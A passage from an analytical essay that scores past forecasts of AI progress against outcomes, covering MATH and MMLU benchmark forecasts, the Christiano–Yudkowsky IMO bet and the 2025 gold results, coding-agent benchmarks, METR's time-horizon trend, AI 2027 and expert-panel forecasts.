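On MATH, all three medians were within six points of the result. Metaculus and Steinhardt overpredicted the score, and Hypermind underpredicted it. On MMLU, Hypermind's median was 14 points too low, and the result again fell far outside its forecasters' distribution. Steinhardt had pointed out in July that Hypermind's forecast of 72.5% was lower than the 74.2% that could be reached by combining two existing models. The forecasters had until mid-August to respond, but their median was still far too low. Some of their forecasts may have been left over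 from 2021, and one participant asked Steinhardt whether people had ever updated them.

He ranked Metaculus and himself roughly equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the XPT, the XPT superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. This ranking is based on only two tests. Also, because the XPT had asked about 2024 rather than 2023, he had to judge its forecasts against Metaculus's forecasts for 2024.

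Metaculus's later record on MATH is also less impressive than its place in the ranking suggests. Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a last median of 76.3% for 2023, with half the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result was below that range, and forecasters had moved further from it since July. Some may have expected OpenAI's excluded result to count. On MMLU, Metaculus's *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* shows a last median of 86.6%, which was almost exactly right. But OpenAI had published GPT-4's score in March, so by then forecasters mostly had to judge whether anyone would beat it before July.

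Private information could also have affected these forecasts, if anyone who knew unpublished results answered the questions. One person who entered both the Hypermind contest and the XPT said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT compared superforecasters and experts more directly by asking both groups the same questions between June and October 2022. The experts, about half of the participants, were specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

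Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate online groups for superforecasters and experts, and forecast again. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, so that people who disagreed could try to persuade one another before submitting new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), whereas the 2016 survey took 12 minutes.

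Three of the questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The Forecasting Research Institute later published the probability each group had given to the outcome.

| Benchmark | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

These figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual score, since the chance of any exact score would be tiny. On that reading, the MATH result was at the superforecasters' 91st percentile and the experts' 79th, and the MMLU result was at the 93rd and 75th. Both groups underpredicted all three scores, though the experts were close on QuALITY. The same improvement in language models raised all three scores, so they aren't independent evidence. Both groups gave an even lower probability to AI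 winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Minerva came out while participants were making their first forecasts, and scored 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters' 95th percentile for June 2024 was only 55% at that stage, which left less than five points for two years of likely progress. Steinhardt concluded that they had missed the announcement, though some may have run out of time to revise. Minerva led them to raise their forecasts considerably by October. One participant cited the first-year results of the Hypermind contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

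The superforecasters would have done far worse if the tournament had stopped in July. The record for June 2024 had to be at least the previous year's 69.6%, which was already nearly 15 points above the 95th percentile of their original forecast.

The AI experts had given much higher figures from the start. Steinhardt thought they might have heard about Minerva before the first deadline. If so, part of their lead came from following the news more closely, which is an advantage in forecasting AI but is different from judging the same facts better. In the final round, after both groups had had months to hear of Minerva, the experts still gave the MATH outcome more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

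The final forecasts were better than Steinhardt feared when he reviewed them in August 2023. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a 25% chance that the MATH score for 2024 would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. Neither score exceeded it, if the institute's figures are the chances of a score at least that high. Steinhardt was right that the experts would forecast these scores better than the superforecasters, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across the tournament's 38 resolved questions, which included some on energy and weapons.

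### The original forecasts for 2024 and 2025

The 2021 contestants expected progress on MATH to speed up, with median forecasts of about 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Official results for 2024 and 2025 are harder to find. Metaculus closed its version of the question in June 2025, then listed it as awaiting resolution, with a ruling scheduled for 29 August.

Earlier results set a minimum for later dates, because a record can't fall. The record in June 2024 was therefore at least the 69.6% from June 2023. The minimum for 2025 is much higher, because Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a separate question on the best score by 1 January 2025, resolved at 94.8%. OpenAI's o1 model had scored about 95% in September 2024.

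| 30 June | Median forecast in 2021 | Best MATH score | Underprediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | 38 points |
| 2023 | About 21% | 69.6% | About 49 points |
| 2024 | About 31% | At least 69.6% | At least 38 points |
| 2025 | About 52% | At least 94.8% | At least 42 points |

The XPT figures help narrow down the actual score for 2024. The AI experts' median forecast was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. If they gave a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, the actual score must have been between 80% and 95%, which means the underprediction for 2024 was at least 49 points.

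The first year's error can also be expressed in time. On a straight line between the contestants' medians for 2024 and 2025, AI would have reached 50.3% around the start of June 2025:

(50.3 − 31) ÷ (52 − 31) ≈ 0.92 of a year after June 2024.

Minerva reached that score in June 2022, almost three years earlier than forecast. The contestants' range for 2025 was about 40% to 60%, and GPT-4 scored above that range two years before the forecast date.

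Forecasts made after Minerva were much closer. In July 2022 the Metaculus medians for MATH were 83% for June 2024 and 88% for June 2025. The 2025 forecast was too low by at least 7 points, compared with at least 42 for the original forecast. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, though, because a forecast of 88% can't be more than 12 points too low.

For MMLU, the Metaculus medians were 88% in 2024 and 93% in 2025. The best models had passed 90% by 2025, so these forecasts were probably within a few points of the actual scores. Differences that small are hard to interpret. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (Mai and Liang, 2024) warned that developers often produced their MMLU scores in inconsistent ways, and retested models with standard prompts to make the results comparable. The forecasting questions accepted developers' own published figures, so part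 of any remaining error could come from how a company ran the test.

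## 2021 to 2026: Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for secondary-school students, requires proofs, whereas a program can score well on MATH with correct final answers alone. Two AI systems reached the IMO's gold-medal score in July 2025. In 2022, the superforecasters in the XPT had put the chance of that at 2.3%.

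### Six problems and a moving cutoff

Contestants get three problems on each of two days, with 4.5 hours a day to solve them. Judges give each solution 0 to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order, so the third and sixth are usually the hardest. About the top 8% of contestants win gold, the next 16% silver and the next 24% bronze.

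The gold cutoff therefore depends on how well people do that year. From 2015 to 2024 it ranged from 24 to 34 points. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025), written just before that year's contest, notes that four complete solutions (28 points) were enough for gold in three of the previous ten years, and that the other seven required five. Problems that are hard for people are not always hard for programs, so an AI system's medal also depends on which problems the organisers pick.

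### Why proofs are harder to train on and to grade

A computer can mark a MATH answer by comparing it with a key, so developers can let a model attempt huge numbers of problems and reinforce whatever reasoning led to right answers, without anyone reading it. Proofs can't be marked this way, because two correct proofs of the same statement may have nothing in common, and one unjustified step can invalidate a page of otherwise sound argument. At the IMO, a contestant who finds the right number but doesn't prove it gets at most one point.

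One way around this is to have the program write in a formal language such as Lean, which makes grading automatic again. But mathematicians have written far less in Lean than in ordinary language, and somebody has to translate each problem first. The alternative is to have the program write ordinary prose and find another way to judge it. Until 2025, most people who thought hard about the IMO expected a program using a formal language to win gold first.

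### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, were looking for a disagreement that would be settled soon, and they settled on the IMO. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano defined the event: in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold under its time limits. Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

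Christiano's first reaction had been that gold was "significantly more than 5 years away". He raised his estimate within the same week, after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs. He also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of any of the four contests, and a very roughly 20% chance that one would win a bronze or silver.

The stake was credibility, which they measured in bits. One bit doubles the weight that an observer should give one forecaster relative to the other. Treating Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, he would gain

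log₂(0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 1 bit

if AI won gold, and Christiano would gain

log₂(0.92 ÷ 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

if it didn't. Christiano also wrote down in advance how a gold would change his other views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would go from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. He warned against reading much more into it, since neither man had spent long on the question and there was practically no trend to extrapolate.

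Some readers thought both numbers were low, and one gave 30%. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that ordinary algebra software could already solve most olympiad geometry if someone translated the problems. He added that in a year with favourable problems, such as 2015, a collection of specialised solvers might score 35 points without being able to solve the hardest problem. He therefore thought gold was much more likely, relative to solving the hardest problem, than Christiano's 8% for gold and 4% for the hardest problem implied.

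### Other forecasts from 2022

In the XPT, the domain experts put the chance of an AI winning gold by July 2025 at 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' figure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The experts also gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters on the three benchmark questions. Across all four questions, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters gave 9.7%.

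These forecasts were still far closer than those machine-learning researchers made in 2016, when their median forecast for AI matching the best Putnam entrants was 2051. But the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast was confident, and they made it after Minerva's results had shown how quickly scores on MATH could jump.

Traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, were much more hopeful. Soon after the market on the bet opened in 2022, one trader pushed the price down from 58% to 40% and called it "a steal on the merits". Few people had traded by then, and the trader complained that the bet would tie up the money for years, which discourages people from correcting a wrong price. The early prices may therefore have been partly luck.

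*I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager made with Michael Vassar after GPT-4's release. The terms explicitly allowed the winning AI to be closed-source.

### July 2024: one point short

Google DeepMind ran two programs on the 2024 problems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 worked in a special language for plane geometry. Together they solved four problems completely and scored 28 points, one point below the gold cutoff of 29.

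AlphaProof's training was somewhat like AlphaGo's. A language model translated many problems from ordinary language into Lean, AlphaProof searched for proofs or disproofs, and DeepMind trained it further on each proof or disproof that the checker accepted. During the attempt, AlphaProof also trained on variations of each contest problem until it could solve the original. This took up to three days for some problems, so even with one more point, the result would have broken the bet's time limit.

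AlphaProof's most impressive success was Problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved. It applied the property given in the problem over and over, in what Epoch AI calls a long and tedious case-by-case analysis, whereas a person would normally prove a series of general facts about the function. The organisers' guide for markers has seven solutions, none of which resembles AlphaProof's. The two problems AlphaProof missed were both in combinatorics, where the setups tend to be unfamiliar, and apparently neither could be solved through repetitive work.

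This is close to what Christiano had feared. In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* before the 2025 contest, he wrote that his main worry in 2022 had been a traditional theorem prover that would solve the easy problems, geometry and some kinds of algebra, and win gold in a year with a cutoff of 28 or less. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics. He also said that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

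His rule for choosing the hardest problem also mattered. It normally picked Problem 6, but switched to Problem 3 if that was combinatorics and Problem 6 was algebra. Both were true in 2024, so AlphaProof's best result, solving Problem 6, wouldn't have counted.

### What forecasters expected in early July 2025

Manifold's price was 69% on the day DeepMind announced the silver-level score. That seems about right or even a little low, since the system was one point short of gold and there was a year to improve it. Yet on 12 July 2025, three days before the contest began, the price was 45%.

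It is hard to say why it fell. Traders had heard almost nothing about AlphaProof for a year. The best evidence on language models came from the 2025 USAMO, the American contest with the same format. MathArena's human graders found that publicly available models could solve only its two easiest problems. Google had said that an unreleased mode of its Gemini model, Deep Think, could solve a third problem. Christiano's comment had also stated strict conditions. For instance, a company couldn't make a hundred attempts and report the one that worked, or adjust its system after seeing the problems.

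Metaculus forecasters were answering narrower questions. On 4 July 2025, their median date for gold was 10 January 2026 for a publicly available language model and 21 June 2026 for an open-source AI.

In March 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had been 21 November 2025, from only 15 forecasters. Over the next four months it moved about seven weeks later, which could be explained just by time passing without a gold medal. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had been open since March 2021. Its forecasters were very unsure of the date, and at one point the middle half of their probability ran from March 2025 to June 2028.

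Epoch AI gave the most detailed forecast. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, and expected that a gold would most likely come from laborious solutions. It was much less optimistic about language models, giving a 60% chance that at least one would solve three problems and a 5% chance that one would produce a clearly creative solution or solve Problem 3 or Problem 6.

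### July 2025: gold in ordinary language

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 out of 42. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Deep Think had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. Both systems worked within the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or human translation.

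The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's solutions by the criteria they used for students, whereas OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and reported a score once they agreed. The gold cutoff that year was 35, so losing a single point would have turned either gold into silver. OpenAI's choice of its own judges therefore leaves some room for doubt, but its proofs are public, and Google's officially marked score makes OpenAI's claim easier to believe.

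OpenAI's team credited general-purpose techniques rather than a system built for olympiads in *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital. These techniques use more computation while the model works on a problem. Google gave its system a collection of good solutions and some general hints about olympiad problems, and the system explored several lines of reasoning in parallel. Neither company published enough for others to repeat the work. DeepSeek's later paper on DeepSeekMath-V2 describes one way to train without an answer key. One model learns from experts' marks how to grade proofs, and a second learns to write proofs that the first accepts.

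The market on the bet jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and later resolved as "yes" when Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

| Forecast | Made | Probability of gold | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | February 2022 | 8% | 0.85 |
| XPT domain experts | 2022 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | February 2022 | 16% | 0.71 |
| Manifold | July 2024 | 69% | 0.10 |
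| Manifold | 12 July 2025 | 45% | 0.30 |

Yudkowsky won, but he too had thought gold unlikely, and one result can't show which man understood AI better. Christiano's other forecast held up because neither system solved Problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest of 2025 by his rule.

Epoch AI underestimated the language models. They solved well over three problems, including Problem 3, which it had given them a 5% chance of solving (a Brier score of 0.90). Its 70% forecast for AlphaProof can't be scored because Google entered Deep Think instead. Epoch AI was right that models were weak at proofs in the spring, but it didn't foresee how much better the unreleased ones already were.

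In July 2026, AI companies claimed perfect scores of 42. If the claims are right, AI achieved what Christiano had given a 4% chance, but at the first contest after his deadline.

### Would other wordings have resolved differently?

The bet's conditions came from the IMO Grand Challenge, which researchers proposed in 2019. The challenge required formal proofs from an open-source program released before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called the open-source rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and dropped it. Christiano later accepted proofs in ordinary language. Without those two changes, the results that settled the bet wouldn't have counted.

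| Condition | Did the July 2025 results meet it? |
|---|---|
| Contest time limits, any kind of proof, closed systems allowed | Yes |
| Formal proofs only | Not OpenAI's or Google's |
| A publicly available language model | No |
| Open source, released before the contest | No |

Shortly afterwards, on 28 July 2025, the company Harmonic announced formal proofs in Lean of the same five problems. These would satisfy the second condition if Harmonic's program kept to the time limits.

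Public access made more difference. In an announcement that Willison reproduced on his blog, OpenAI said it didn't plan to release a model this good at mathematics for several months. DeepSeekMath-V2, whose weights anyone can download, has a reported gold-level score on the 2025 problems, but it came out that November, too late to be entered in July. Some forecasters had allowed for the delay. On 4 July 2025, Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) showed a 17% chance for 2025 and 32% for 2026. The question concerns a prize from the trading firm XTX Markets for a publicly shared model. Eight days later, Manifold's traders, who could count closed systems, put the chance at 45%.

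AlphaProof exceeded the competition's time limits in 2024 by taking three days, but this did not decide whether it won gold, because its 28 points were one short of the threshold. In any of the three years when 28 points won gold, the same performance would have started an argument about whether a gold-level score counts if it takes longer than the rules allow.

Christiano estimated that allowing attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year would have raised his forecast from 8% to only about 10%. He expected a much larger increase if attempts on any past olympiad had been allowed at any time, because developers could then have picked a year whose problems suited their program.

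## 2021 to 2026: Writing software

In 2016 the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 50% chance of writing good Python code by mid-2026. OpenAI had a model that could write short Python functions by July 2021. Later forecasts were about harder work, such as fixing large programs that people use, and they predicted sometimes faster and sometimes slower progress than occurred.

### Quicksort and Codex

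Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when AI could write concise, efficient and readable Python for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard way of sorting a list. The system would get only a description of what counts as a sorted list and several examples of quicksort sorting lists. The ten-year figure comes from the question's first wording. Grace and colleagues pooled 36 answers from both wordings and got a median of 8.2 years, or summer 2024.

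In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further on 159 gigabytes of Python from the code-sharing site GitHub. They tested it on HumanEval, 164 problems they wrote by hand because GitHub already held solutions to most published ones. Each problem describes a small function in English, and an answer counts as correct if it passes automatic checks. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and GPT-3 solved none.

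With 100 attempts at each problem, Codex solved 70.2%. One problem asked for a function to undo a simple code that rotates letters in groups of three. A single attempt worked only 0.5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 100 works is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

Somebody still has to find the attempt that works, and outside a test there may be no checks to run.

Levermore judged that AI had met the Python milestone by February 2023, more than three years before the ten-year median. If Codex counts, AI met it five years early. The surveyed researchers had given a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, which implies about 20% by mid-2021 by linear interpolation. Codex was therefore early, but their forecast did not make that very unlikely. A strict judge could also object that GitHub contains many copies of quicksort, while the survey described a system that had to work from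 a description and examples alone.

### Tests on real software

HumanEval problems take a few lines of code to solve. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from real open-source Python projects, such as the web toolkit Django. Each begins with a GitHub report of a bug or missing feature. The AI system gets the report and the project's code, works out which files to change, and edits them. It succeeds if the edited program passes a set of tests.

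An agent is a language model joined to a program, called a scaffold, that lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 33% on SWE-bench Verified for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold. The same model scored 62.2% in the best public scaffold.

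Three other agent benchmarks appear in the forecasts below. Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, in which the agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. OSWorld has 361 simple jobs on a desktop computer, such as adding page numbers to a document. RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. The starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1, so an agent that beats the expert's result scores above 1.

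### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the best scores on these benchmarks by the end of the year. It recruited its 421 respondents mainly through its newsletter and X. According to Epoch AI, 73% of them said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. About two-thirds answered after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. The model raised the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7%.

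| Benchmark | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result | Forecast gain | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 16 points | 9 points |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 27 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 36 points | 48 points |

These are good forecasts by the standard of the 2021 MATH contest. The one for SWE-bench Verified is arguably the weakest, because its error of seven points was only slightly smaller than the nine-point error of a forecast that assumed no progress after o3. On Cybench, the respondents were off by 20 points, but the same no-progress forecast would have been off by 47.

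A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons why the median was too low. Some respondents relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the trend in past scores. Many also expected AI companies to withhold high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second mistake was about what companies would publish, so it is weak evidence of how well the respondents judged AI's abilities.

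Those who forecast high scores on SWE-bench Verified had sensible arguments. Models trained to reason at length before answering suit this kind of task, and companies tune their models for the benchmark because they advertise the results. Benchmark scores also tend to climb quickly once they have left the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the record hadn't come closer to 90%. One clue is that the many models it had tested could together solve 87% of the problems, so a score of 88% would have required a single system to do slightly better than all of them combined. Faulty problems in the test may also have held scores down.

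The near-perfect forecast for RE-Bench was partly luck. The result of 1.13 came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and stronger models might have scored higher. Some respondents had forecast more than 1.82, roughly the highest possible score. The organisers changed most of OSWorld's tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the result aren't for exactly the same test.

Respondents could also give 80% credible intervals, and between 127 and 149 people gave valid ones for each benchmark. The result fell inside 87% of the intervals for both SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 86% for OSWorld and 70% for Cybench. These rates are close to the 80% expected of well-calibrated people, though four results is a small sample, and one surprising result can make many people's intervals miss at once. The median forecast was also almost exact on FrontierMath, a test of very hard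 mathematics problems, but far too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public concern about AI.

AI Futures Project's survey *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* is weak evidence that machines will outperform people at every cognitive task by 2030. Half the respondents expected this, and their benchmark forecasts were about right, but respondents who expected it later were just as accurate on the benchmarks. People who agree about next year's scores can disagree by decades about what those scores imply about that date.

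### A formula based on chat ratings

In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast three of the same benchmarks with a formula. They started from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one, which gives each model an Elo rating. The best models' ratings had risen in a nearly straight line over time. The formula extends that line to a future date and converts the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve:

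score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × rating)),

where a and b come from fitting the curve to existing models. (For RE-Bench, they stretched the curve to a maximum of 1.67.) To test the method, they fitted it to older models from a set of 38 and predicted newer ones on six other benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a formula that went straight from date to score.

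| Benchmark | Formula, for January 2026 | AI Digest median, for end of 2025 | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula was slightly closer than the survey on two benchmarks and much worse on the third. Its forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are for models using the best public scaffolds. Pimpale and colleagues also gave lower forecasts of 54% and 55% for models in their own simple scaffold, but those can't be checked against public records.

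The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from models that didn't reason at length before answering. That may explain much of the RE-Bench error. METR, which had supplied the RE-Bench scores, had also made little effort to get the best out of the models. The formula gave December 2026 as the date for expert-level performance on RE-Bench, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that level about a year early. This was within the interval, but the interval was nearly eight years wide, so it was a weak test of the forecast.

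### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take people. This allows it to compare models that no single ordinary benchmark could separate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working time, and the model itself may work much faster or slower.

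Their 170 tasks range from a second to many hours. Picking out which of four files is a certain kind of program takes a person three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. It then fitted a curve to each model's results:

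chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 50%, so the model is equally likely to succeed or fail when t equals h.

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, or 22 minutes, then β was about 0.86 (ln 4 ÷ ln 5). On that curve, o3 would have about a 22% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

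In the first version of this work, published in March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The later version that includes o3 gives 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. If that continued, AI would complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) half the time by about mid-2029. But the estimate from 2024 models alone was 143 days, which would bring the date forward to 2027 or even late 2026. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the faster trend because it rested on so few models.

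The faster trend proved more accurate. In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes, up from 22 minutes for o3 about a year earlier.

| Basis | 80% horizon a year after o3 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 207 days | About 75 minutes |
| Doubling every 143 days | About 129 minutes |
| Measured, Mythos Preview | 186 minutes |

Going from 22 to 186 minutes takes 3.1 doublings, or one every 118 days:

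365 ÷ log₂(186 ÷ 22) ≈ 118.

Assuming that o3's 80% horizon was a quarter or a sixth of its 50% horizon, instead of a fifth, gives 132 or 109 days. This is a rough estimate because METR also changed its tasks in the meantime, but other readings in 2026 were also near four months. Four months is well below the interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval allowed for chance in the choice of tasks and in the models' attempts at them, but not for a change in the trend.

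The length of the horizon is less certain than its growth, because it depends on whom METR timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do two hours of a maintainer's work. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, though they improved on these about as quickly as on other tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 tasks, finds that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, but that the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

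### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research by 2027. It predicted scores of 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld by mid-2025. At the end of the year, the top score on SWE-bench Verified was still below 85%, while the top score on OSWorld had passed 65%.

The authors graded the scenario themselves in early 2026. They estimated that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later estimate was nearer 75%. The story has a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At a constant 65% of the pace, that would take

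23 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 35 months,

which moves it to March 2028. At 75%, it would come in about November 2027. The arithmetic is crude, because progress in the story speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. Still, a scenario that many readers found absurdly fast was wrong by less than a factor of two in its first year. Nor was it the authors' median forecast. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and Epoch AI gives co-author Eli Lifland's as around 2031 at one point.

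Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, also did well in the AI Digest survey. Of 413 ranked forecasters, Jonas Vollmer came 10th, co-author Thomas Larsen 16th and Kokotajlo 41st. These are only the staff who agreed to have their names published. All three did especially well on Cybench, where most people guessed too low. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two did worst on RE-Bench, in each case because they guessed too high.

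Their forecasts have since moved earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The reasons included newly tested models and METR's revised measurements. The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Companies are unlikely to face that choice or to say honestly which option they would take, so somebody will have to judge from indirect evidence whether the milestone has been reached.

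### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations in New York that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "three to six months". Within twelve months, he added, it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026. He expected programmers still to decide what a program should do and how its parts fit together.

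He didn't say whose code he meant. If he meant code in general, which is the natural reading, the first forecast was wrong. In April 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that engineers had accepted. Satya Nadella put Microsoft's share at perhaps 20 to 30%. Google's share would have had to almost triple in five months to reach 90%, and Microsoft's to at least triple. Both figures come from the companies themselves, which sell AI programming tools and so had little reason to understate them.

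In October 2025 Amodei defended the forecast by saying it was already true within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. He gave no measurement that outsiders could check. Even if he was right, these companies were among the heaviest users of AI for programming, and a forecast about them alone would have been much less striking in March.

The share of code is also a poor measure of the share of work. An agent that writes 1,000 lines where an engineer would have written 100 raises AI's share without getting more done. Companies may also differ on whether they count a line that a person began and an autocomplete tool finished, or a script that somebody ran once and deleted.

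Amodei gave no probability. If "I think we'll be there" meant 80%, the first forecast has a Brier score of 0.64. The second can hardly be scored, because he said only that it "may" happen.

### Two forecasts by the LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public since 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In November and December 2025, it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest-style programming problems. The median expert predicted that the best AI score would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the forecast for 2030 about five years early.

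The error looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader pointed out that the hard section of that set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. If the 15 are a random sample of such problems, solving five is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much. The question also resolves on the best score any model achieves, so a lucky result counts in full.

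The panel's second forecast concerned METR's 80% time horizon, which stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR published the Mythos Preview result of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That result was already above the public's median and only about 18 minutes below the experts', with nearly eight months of the year left.

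The longer-range forecasts also look cautious. Experts gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Starting from 3.1 hours and doubling every 118 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in autumn 2026. At METR's original trend of doubling every 207 days, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

However, METR may not be able to confirm an 80% horizon of eight hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks as long as a working year, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with 50% horizons above 16 hours. If a model's 50% horizon is about five times its 80% horizon, as usual, Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a 50% horizon of 15.5 hours, already close to the limit. An 80% horizon of eight hours would imply a 50% horizon of about 40 hours.

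The AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026 and stopped accepting forecasts on 25 January. The forecasts cover AI progress over the whole year, so nobody can score them in full until it ends.

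## 2024 to 2026: Research mathematics and open problems

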